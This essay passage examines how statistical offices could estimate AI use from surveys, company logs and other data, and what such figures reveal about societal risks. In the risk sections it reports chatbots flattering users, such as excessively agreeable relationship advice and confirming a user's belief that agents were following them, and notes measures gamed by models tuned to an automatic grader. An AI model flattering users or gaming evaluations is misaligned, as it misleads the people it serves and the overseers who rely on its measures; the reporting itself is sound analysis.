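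Labelling errors are even larger. If each company's work share may be off by five percentage points, and the errors are independent, the combined 42% is uncertain by about 3.3 points. If all the companies use the same instructions, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the uncertainty is the full five points. Using the same instructions makes the companies' figures comparable, but it also makes their errors harder to average out.

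A missing company can matter more than any of this. Suppose C refuses to share its data. The estimate from A and B alone is 47%. If the office knows roughly how many messages C handles but nothing about their purpose, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 54%. If B refuses instead, the estimate from A and C is 27%, and the possible range is 19% to 48%. The office should publish these ranges beside its main figure, because a margin of error based on sampling alone would greatly understate the uncertainty.

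### Web traffic, browsing, payments and donated histories

Other sources can fill some of the gaps, though none of them could replace the surveys or the logs.

Web traffic is the best source for estimating the size of a service that won't share its data. The OECD's AI policy team, which describes its method in *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, takes Similarweb's estimates of visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites, counts anyone who visits more than one of the three only once, and divides the total by population. Similarweb combines a panel of millions of internet users with data from websites. Across 37 countries, the average share of people using the chatbots rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later. In Singapore it rose from 36% to 63%.

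The team checked its figures against Eurostat's survey and a Microsoft estimate and calls them strongly aligned, which seems generous. The correlation with Eurostat's country figures is 0.63, so the traffic data account for only about 40% of the variation between countries, too little to rank countries with similar levels of use. The method also leaves out phone apps, AI built into other software, and requests through programming interfaces. However, it gives monthly figures for countries that survey AI use once a year or not at all. It offers only hints about what people use AI for. For example, Claude's visitors also tend to visit the programming site GitHub, while ChatGPT's tend to visit YouTube and Instagram.

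Browsing panels give better hints about what people use AI for. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) used records from more than 200,000 American households whose members let the research company Comscore track their home computers between 2021 and 2024 in return for incentives such as free software. They compared browsing in the half-hour around each visit to ChatGPT with the browsing of similar households that never used it. Most use came during activities such as study, job search and research, rather than leisure browsing.

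A panel of this kind also includes people who don't use AI, and it shows what users did before they started. Blank and colleagues could therefore estimate that adopting ChatGPT increased leisure browsing and left time on productive sites unchanged. Their estimated increase of about 150 log points would mean that leisure browsing more than quadrupled, which is hard to believe of an average household. The lack of data from phones and workplace computers is a more serious problem for national statistics. The other websites people visit around the time they use ChatGPT are also only a clue to what they use it for, because someone can ask about a rash while watching a football match in another tab.

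Payment data are most informative about firms. The spending-management company Ramp argues in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that its own figure, then 46.6% of businesses, was closer to the truth than official estimates of 3% to 9%. Ramp was right that the old Census question was too narrow, as the jump in the official estimate after the rewording showed. But Ramp's customers aren't a representative sample of American businesses, and Goldschlag warns that its index can't show national trends without reweighting. In a combined estimate, payment records would be most useful for showing which firms pay for several AI services at once, an overlap that managers may not report accurately. According to Goldschlag, the Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey for 2025 is also set to ask firms what they spend on AI, though only the results for 2023 were out by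 mid-2026.

Of these sources, only donated chat histories contain the requests themselves, and donors can share their histories from every service they use. Histories from a few hundred donors could be used to test the assumption that people who use both A and B behave like other users of A, but the sample would be too small and too self-selected to produce national totals.

### Two American designs

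*Counting AI*, an article for the Brookings think tank by the economists Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson, proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index that combines surveys with company data. The index builds on an idea from *The U.S. Needs A Generative AI Intensity Index* (New, Meyjes and Carson, 2025). AI providers already meter the tokens or queries they process. Under the proposal, they would convert these into "normalized token equivalents", a common unit for text and images, and report totals by industry and region without identifying any customer. Surveys such as Gallup's quarterly panel would supply the number of users, and the providers' data would update the index between surveys, much as new economic data update the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow forecast. The standards institute NIST would set the technical rules.

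Makridis and Brynjolfsson want the index to guide electricity planning and to give early warning of changes in jobs, but it suits electricity planning much better. Suppose that people use service B mainly for agents, and that its messages take ten times as many tokens as messages on the other services. Work would then be 69% of all tokens, compared with 42% of messages and 28% for the average user. The common unit makes tokens comparable between models but doesn't convert them into people or hours, so an index by industry would mostly rank industries by how many agents they run.

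Sorting the tokens by industry is also harder than the proposal implies. Goldschlag points out that industry codes belong to establishments, while a provider's records may describe whole firms, and doubts that AI companies have the information to assign the codes. Goldschlag's own proposal avoids this problem by having AI companies give statistical agencies information on the businesses that buy their services. The agencies would match this information to their confidential registers, much as they already match the owners of patents. They would then know each customer's industry and size, and could link the customers to payroll records to see whether heavy users of AI hire differently.

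This is the better design for measuring use by sector because it relies on codes the agency has already assigned. But unlike the Brookings design, it requires companies to hand over their customers' names. It also misses workers who use their own accounts, whose industry can be learned only through a survey.

### Three ways to get the data

The easiest arrangement is the current one, where companies choose what to publish. It costs the public nothing and has produced most of what we know about what people use AI for. But a company can change its categories or stop publishing at any time.

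The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senators Warner and Budd introduced in April, would organise this voluntary publication. AI companies and their large customers could report to the Labor Department how interactions divide among activities such as writing and coding, with breakdowns by state or city, by adult age group and over time. The department would pool the figures in a public database without naming the contributors. Federal agencies could not treat a company worse for not taking part.

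The bill lists "distributions" of interactions, not totals, so the department might know that 80% of service B's use is for work without knowing how much weight to give B. And because the database can't attribute data to any company, readers wouldn't know when a company joined or left. If B joined after A and C, the published work share would rise from 27% to 42% even if nobody's use had changed.

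Agreements between companies and a statistical agency are firmer, because the agency can set the definitions and learn who is missing. Another Senate bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in December 2025, would set up a programme for such agreements. Under the text in AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025), the Labor Department could sign data-sharing or licensing agreements with companies that volunteer. It would have to establish uniform definitions, look for selection bias and normally publish statistics every six months. The agencies would also have to add or improve AI questions in five federal surveys within a year, including how intensively and how often people use AI. The bill therefore covers both company data and surveys, but companies could still refuse to take part, and those that refuse may have the most unusual users.

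Witnesses at a Senate hearing in July 2026 supported better data. One, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center, asked for standard definitions "so that we compare apples to apples", according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). In August, Allwork.Space reported that the bill was still in committee, where the Senate had also sent the Workforce Transparency Act. The Economic Innovation Group, which published Goldschlag's report, also cites the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, as a sign of agreement that action is needed. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

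The strongest route is a legal right to the data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3018* (2024) amended the EU's law on statistics. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2023)402*, which reproduces the reasoning behind the amendment, says that statistical offices should have lasting access to privately held data under fair, predictable and proportionate rules, at reasonable cost and without excessive burdens on firms. It describes this data as what private entities hold as a result of their activity, which is broad enough to include usage logs. The European Commission argued in its proposal that national rules differed and that common rules would treat companies in several countries fairly (EU Monitor, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)402*).

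A legal right to company data addresses the refusals that make voluntary figures so fragile, and it holds all companies to the same rules. But users may trust a chatbot less if a government office can demand data from its records, even if only counts. Companies may also fight requests in court, which takes years and is too slow for a statistic that changes quickly. A law also can't produce data that nobody recorded. Google, for example, can't classify requests made through its programming interface from the European Economic Area. It makes sense to start with voluntary agreements, which let both sides find out what can be measured from the logs, and to keep the legal right for companies that refuse.

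New York's AI Labor Information Act would instead require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce and business practices. In August 2026 its supporters were calling on the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Employers know things that AI companies don't, such as whether they cut a job, but their reports, like managers' survey answers, can miss chatbot use that staff don't disclose.

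### Cost, burden and influence

Combining sources should take less work than asking more survey questions. The Census Bureau's last AI supplement took about 20 minutes to answer and drew 117,000 responses, or about 39,000 hours of businesses' time. The largest AI companies already label their conversations, so adding another set of categories would be fairly little work for them. Building such a system would be a significant expense for a small company, so an office could reasonably exempt it. The exemption should depend on the number of messages, because a threshold based on users might have exempted company B.

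The government's share of the cost is modest. The PREPARE Act would authorise $7 million over five years for data sharing and nothing extra for the survey questions. The Workforce Transparency Act would provide no money, although it would have the Labor Department produce a database, guidance, regulations and an annual report.

The larger worry is that companies will shape the figures, since a high share of work use impresses business customers and a low share of fully automated tasks may calm legislators. The Workforce Transparency Act would leave them room to do this. It excludes anything that a company "has contractually defined as confidential", so a company could use its contracts to limit which uses are made public. The department could go to court only over knowing and wilful misrepresentation, and choosing a flattering definition would be unlikely to qualify. The PREPARE Act is better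 on this point because companies would have to describe their methods, gaps and possible biases. It would also ban the use of the data for regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases. That would weaken companies' motive to distort the data, but regulators couldn't act on what they learned from it.

An office can also write the labelling instructions itself and keep some of the test conversations secret, so that a company can't tune its software to them. When a company changes its model, it should run the old and new ones side by side for a few months.

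Even if every company behaves well, confidentiality rules could prevent a statistical office from publishing the national estimate, because there are so few large AI companies. Offices normally withhold a total when one or two firms dominate it, because a competitor could work out their figures. In the example, A can subtract its own 600 million work messages from the published 1,475 million and learn that its two rivals have 875 million between them. Anyone who knows the market would guess that nearly all of those are B's. To publish the estimate, the office might need the companies to waive this protection for the totals, or the law to make an exception.

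## What usage statistics can and cannot show about risks to society

Governments want figures on AI use partly to notice harm early. Some harm builds up through ordinary use by many people, for example when hospital staff gradually stop checking what an AI writes. Other harm comes from rare events, such as one person using a chatbot to plan an attack. National statistics are fairly good at showing slow changes in common behaviour but nearly useless for finding rare events.

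### Where gradual risks would appear

No single figure would cover all the gradual risks, because each would appear in a different part of the classification:

| Risk | Where the signal would appear | What the figures would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance in health, finance or public administration | Delegation, by sector | Whether staff check the AI's work |
| Dependence on a few suppliers | The model behind each use, which none of the five axes records | Whether different models fail together |
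| Emotional dependence | Purpose and activity, followed per person over time | Whether AI caused the problem |
| Loss of skills | Delegation, by occupation and activity | Whether people can still do the work alone |
| Loss of control over personal decisions | Delegation in private uses, especially advice | Whether the decision fitted the person's values |

How much people delegate to AI is the most useful measure for assessing risks at work. Two benefits agencies could have the same adoption rate but different risks. In one, officials mostly use AI to find information, so an error gives an official a wrong fact, which a colleague may catch. In the other, most use is unattended, and AI may be rejecting claims that no person has read.

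Figures on delegation to AI also need to be reported with the activity delegated. On Anthropic's five-point scale of AI autonomy, calculations, translations and simple questions score lowest, while games and presentations score high because they leave the AI more choices. A hospital's use of AI to translate dosage instructions would therefore score low, even though a mistake could kill someone.

Usage figures cannot measure lost skills. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI dropped by about 6% after three months of working with AI support. Researchers could see the decline only because they tested the clinicians without the AI. Surveys can't replace such tests, because people may misjudge their own skills. In its 2026 survey, Anthropic found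 that the users who delegate most to Claude feel that their skills are growing in value. They may be right, but their confidence isn't evidence that they could still do the work alone. A health ministry can, however, use delegation figures to decide which occupations to test first.

To measure dependence on suppliers, the classification would have to record which model each product uses, and it doesn't. Suppose ten firms sell AI software to hospitals, and seven of them build on the same model. A survey of hospitals would find ten suppliers and what looks like a healthy market, but one fault in the shared model could affect seven of the ten products. Bengio and colleagues warn that a small number of models already underlie applications in health care, finance and education, and that separately developed models may also share weaknesses. Hospitals often won't know which model their software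 uses, so a statistical office would have to ask the software firms or the AI companies. The confidentiality rule on dominant firms would then hinder a warning about dependence when it mattered most.

### Emotional use

Emotional harm seems to depend more on why people use a chatbot than on the type of product. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds that documented cases have generally involved people who used a chatbot for romantic interaction or mental health support. Only some of these chatbots were sold as companions. A survey that asked only about "companion apps" would miss people who use a general chatbot in the same way.

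Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) is the largest early count of personal conversations driven by emotional or psychological needs, including coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic roleplay. Software searched about 4.5 million conversations, leaving out requests to write stories and other content, and roleplay with fewer than four messages from the user. It found 131,484 such conversations, or 2.9% of those searched. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of those searched.

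These shares are weak evidence of how people use other products, because Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic roleplay. Anthropic also didn't follow individual users, so it could not study dependence. The companionship share could come from a few people who mostly talk to Claude for company or from many who occasionally do, and only the first pattern would worry a health ministry.

OpenAI does count users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many show signs of mental distress or strong attachment in a given week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the shares into people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time:

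| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some cases more than once. For suicide, the share of messages includes implicit signs, but the share of users includes only explicit ones.

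A weekly share doesn't show how long people's strong attachment lasts. If the same 1.2 million people show it every week, the total for a year is also 1.2 million, and many of them probably need help. If different people show it each week, the total is about 62 million, most of whom showed it in only one week. OpenAI could tell these cases apart by following accounts over several months, and it could publish only the totals.

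The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT causes distress. OpenAI points out that such symptoms exist in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some users who experience them. Bengio and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people who are already vulnerable use AI more. To tell whether chatbots cause distress or distressed people use them more, researchers would need to follow people from before they started using chatbots and compare them with similar people who never did. The weekly counts are still useful because they show how many people in crisis a chatbot has to respond to well, whether or not it contributed to the crisis.

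### Advice and loss of control

Some people let AI make decisions they would normally make themselves. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. About 6% of these were from people asking what they should do in their own lives. The increase from 2.9% the year before doesn't mean that such use doubled, because the new definition covers practical questions about jobs, money and health, and the filter stops heavy users from being counted many times.

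Claude gave excessively agreeable answers in 9% of the guidance conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations but, by these figures, about a third of the excessively agreeable ones. A national total for "advice" would not show this, so an office would need to break advice down by subject.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for conversations that might leave people less in control of their lives. Under its definition, this may happen when a user comes to believe something false, hands moral judgements to the AI, or lets it make decisions that ought to express the user's own values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, because someone can, for example, rely on satellite navigation and forget how to steer by the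 stars without losing control of anything important.

A study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 used a small model to discard irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger model to rate the rest from "none" to "severe" on each measure. The most common severe rating was for potential for false beliefs, at 0.076%, or about one conversation in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. Flattery was a more common cause than invented facts. For example, the AI confirmed a user's belief that government agents were following them.

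The potential for harm varied widely by topic, which the average does not show. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of the sample. If programmers used Claude twice as much, the overall rate would fall even if conversations about relationships stayed the same.

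The severe rates are less certain than the sample size suggests. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose test on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The 0.076% severe rate depends on the line between moderate and severe, which this test hardly checks because ratings one level apart count as agreement.

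The main figures also describe what a conversation could lead to, not what happened afterwards. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they regretted actions they had delegated to the AI, or similar evidence, in 0.018%. They regard these as lower bounds, since someone who regrets sending an AI-written message to an ex-partner may never tell the AI. That is plausible, but wrongly labelled conversations could make the figures too high.

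To measure changes over time, the researchers had to use more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations sooner. The rate of moderate or severe cases rose from late 2024 to late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. New models, changes in who left ratings, and users growing more willing to confide could all have contributed. Users also rated the moderate or severe cases higher than the average conversation, so a government that relied on satisfaction surveys would probably miss the problem.

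### Why averages fail for rare events

Suppose one person in 100,000 uses AI to prepare a serious crime. A survey of 10,000 people would include 0.1 such users on average, so about nine in ten surveys would find none. A survey that found one would suggest a rate of one in 10,000, ten times too high. The office would need about 300,000 respondents for a 95% chance of finding even one, assuming that criminals answered honestly. Careless answers, a problem in measuring any rare use, would also outnumber the true ones. If 0.5% of respondents reported such use by mistake, a survey of 10,000 would record 50 false cases.

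Usage logs solve the problem of sample size but not the problem of errors. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches every harmful one and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. In a million conversations:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,100 | about 998,900 | 1,000,000 |

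Only 100 of the 1,100 flagged conversations, about 9%, are harmful, even though the classifier labels 99.9% of all conversations correctly.

Trends are just as unreliable. If harmful conversations doubled from 100 to 200, the number flagged would rise from 1,100 to 1,200. An increase in the false-alarm rate from 0.10% to 0.11% would produce the same result with no change in the number of harmful conversations. A company could easily cause such an increase by updating the model that labels conversations.

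In a footnote to its mental health figures, OpenAI compares this problem to testing for a rare disease. It estimates that 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000 would produce that figure even if no user had any symptoms. OpenAI doesn't publish the classifier's error rates beside its estimates, so readers can't correct for them. It warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably.

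Reviewers can check a sample of flagged conversations to estimate how many are harmful. Finding the cases the classifier missed takes far more work. If it had caught only 50 of the 100 harmful conversations, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 unflagged ones, on average, to find one missed case.

### Incident reports

Governments learn about rare events mainly from incident reports, in which a company, a victim or a journalist describes something that went wrong. These reports can describe what the AI did, who was hurt and which safeguard failed, but they can't show how common the problem is, because many incidents go unreported and the reports don't include the uses that went well.

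Researchers can use usage statistics to turn counts of AI incidents into rates. If hospitals report 20 AI incidents one year and 40 the next, while their use of AI triples, incidents per use have fallen by a third, assuming hospitals report as readily as before. Without the usage figures, a newspaper could accurately report that incidents had doubled but miss the fall in the rate.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes linking the two sources in this way. The paper compares this with drug safety in the United States, where the regulator combines doctors' reports about individual patients with monitoring of the whole population, and can then add a warning label or withdraw the drug. Its evidence from other industries suggests that reports alone do little. In health care, reporting works best when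 it leads to standard corrective actions.

### The case for government access to usage data

Companies test AI models before release, but they can't anticipate everything people will do with them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both call for monitoring after release. This monitoring combines data on which organisations use a model, how people use the applications built on it, and what harm results.

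Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in ineffective rules, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Better usage data would make the dilemma less severe. Bengio and colleagues list limited access to data on how people use AI among the main obstacles to judging its effects on human autonomy, and say that researchers studying jobs often have to rely on estimates of which occupations AI *could* affect.

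Stein and colleagues argue that governments have to take the lead because researchers and charities lack access, and companies have little reason to publish. They suggest starting by asking companies for a short list of data, including the volume of use by industry code and region, the intended use of requests (such as screening CVs or therapy), the number of requests refused, and the minutes each month that a model was unavailable. Much of this would fit the national estimate already described, but companies would need to report refusals and downtime separately.

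The argument for collecting usage statistics is strongest for gradual risks. A government could have a decade of figures on how much work hospital staff delegate to AI before anyone proves harm, and it couldn't collect those figures afterwards. For rare events, the statistics are useful mostly because they give the total amount of use, which is needed to calculate how often such events occur.

### The EU's high-risk list

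A statistical office that wanted to report on risky uses could use the list in *Annex III* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and training, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, explains that a system counts as high-risk when somebody uses it in one of these areas *and* for one of the purposes listed there. An AI that drafts a school's newsletter is used in education, but not for a listed purpose.

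Companies have to learn the Annex III categories anyway, which mean the same thing in every EU country. The obligations for systems in these categories now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of the 2026 amendments by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The delay gives statistical offices time to measure how common these uses are before the rules apply, which would later help show whether the rules changed anything.

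The list matches the existing codes poorly, however. ISIC puts police, immigration offices and courts together under public administration, so one sector covers three of the eight areas. Employment cuts across every sector, because any firm can use AI to rank job applicants. Biometrics is closer to a technique than a sector. An office would therefore have to code the list as a separate variable, with a category for uses that aren't on it.

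The law classifies AI systems by their intended purpose, while statisticians count what people do with them. A manager who pastes ten CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best three is screening applicants, even if the chatbot's maker never intended that use. Surveying people about this behaviour could reveal uses that a register of high-risk products would miss.

The list does not account for delegation. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. This makes sense for a law, since companies could otherwise escape the rules by having an employee click "approve". But a bank where staff reconsider every AI credit score and a bank where nobody looks at them would fall in the same category. A risk table should break down each use on the list by how much people delegate to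 the AI.

The list's largest gap is private life. Its biometrics entry covers systems that recognise emotions, but no entry covers people becoming attached to a chatbot. The list also omits lost skills and dependence on one supplier. It can provide a useful extra column in national statistics on AI use, but an office that published only that column would miss most of the gradual risks.

### Late figures, disguised use and gamed measures

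Official figures, such as those from the EU's household survey, can take months to go from interviews to publication, but a company can change how its chatbot behaves in a day. OpenAI estimates that one update reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, so a survey from the month before would not reflect how the chatbot now responds. Delay matters much less for risks that develop over years, such as dependence on suppliers or delegation to AI in public offices. Monthly counts from companies, checked against a yearly survey, would be fast enough to track those.

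People who intend harm will disguise it. A fraudster can tell a chatbot that he is writing a crime novel, or run a freely downloadable model on his own computer, where no company keeps a log. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that usage data from such models would be hard to collect at scale. Misuse figures therefore cover people who were careless enough to use a monitored service, and the figures may fall because criminals have moved elsewhere. Ordinary users have less reason to hide what they do, though embarrassment can still lead them to, as it does in surveys.

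A measure can also become unreliable once somebody has a reason to improve the figure. If a government punished companies for high rates of misuse, the easiest response would be to detect less of it, a danger that Stein and colleagues list beside their own proposal. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones. Its categories can change for honest reasons, but readers would find it hard to tell whether a revision was made to improve the figures.

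Even a sincere attempt to improve a model can make a measure less informative. After finding the high rate of flattery in relationship advice, Anthropic trained newer models on invented conversations of that kind, with another copy of Claude grading the answers. In a test that continued real conversations in which earlier models had been too agreeable, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice. The improvement is probably real, since it extended to other subjects. But a model trained to score well with one automatic grader may also score well with a similar one without giving better advice. Keeping test conversations secret would help, as it would with labelling software.

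### From monitoring to surveillance

The most serious objection is that a government may start by counting conversations and later investigate the people in them, since the same software can do both. Once a company labels users who show signs of psychosis, the police, an insurer or an immigration office may ask for their names.

The false-alarm calculation is a strong argument against allowing this. With 100 million conversations a day, the classifier described above would flag about 110,000, of which about 100,000 would be harmless. If officials investigated them all, most of the people they questioned would be novelists, nurses, worried parents and others who had typed something that looked alarming. Statisticians can subtract the expected number of false alarms from a total, but that doesn't show which people were flagged by mistake.

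Fear of investigation would also harm users and make the statistics less accurate. Someone with suicidal thoughts who expects a visit from the police may stop asking for help, and the published rate would then fall while the danger grew. Stein and colleagues recommend that as few employees as possible see personal data and that companies tell users clearly about any data they share with governments. These precautions are sensible, but they work only if whoever holds the data shows restraint.

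The firmer safeguard is the arrangement proposed earlier, in which companies send only counts and the law bans using the codes against individual users. This would do little to limit the measurement of gradual risks, which requires only totals by sector, purpose and delegation. A company may still need to look for dangerous conversations to protect people, but that work should have its own legal rules. Governments would lose some ability to find rare offenders through national statistics, which are poorly suited to that task anyway.
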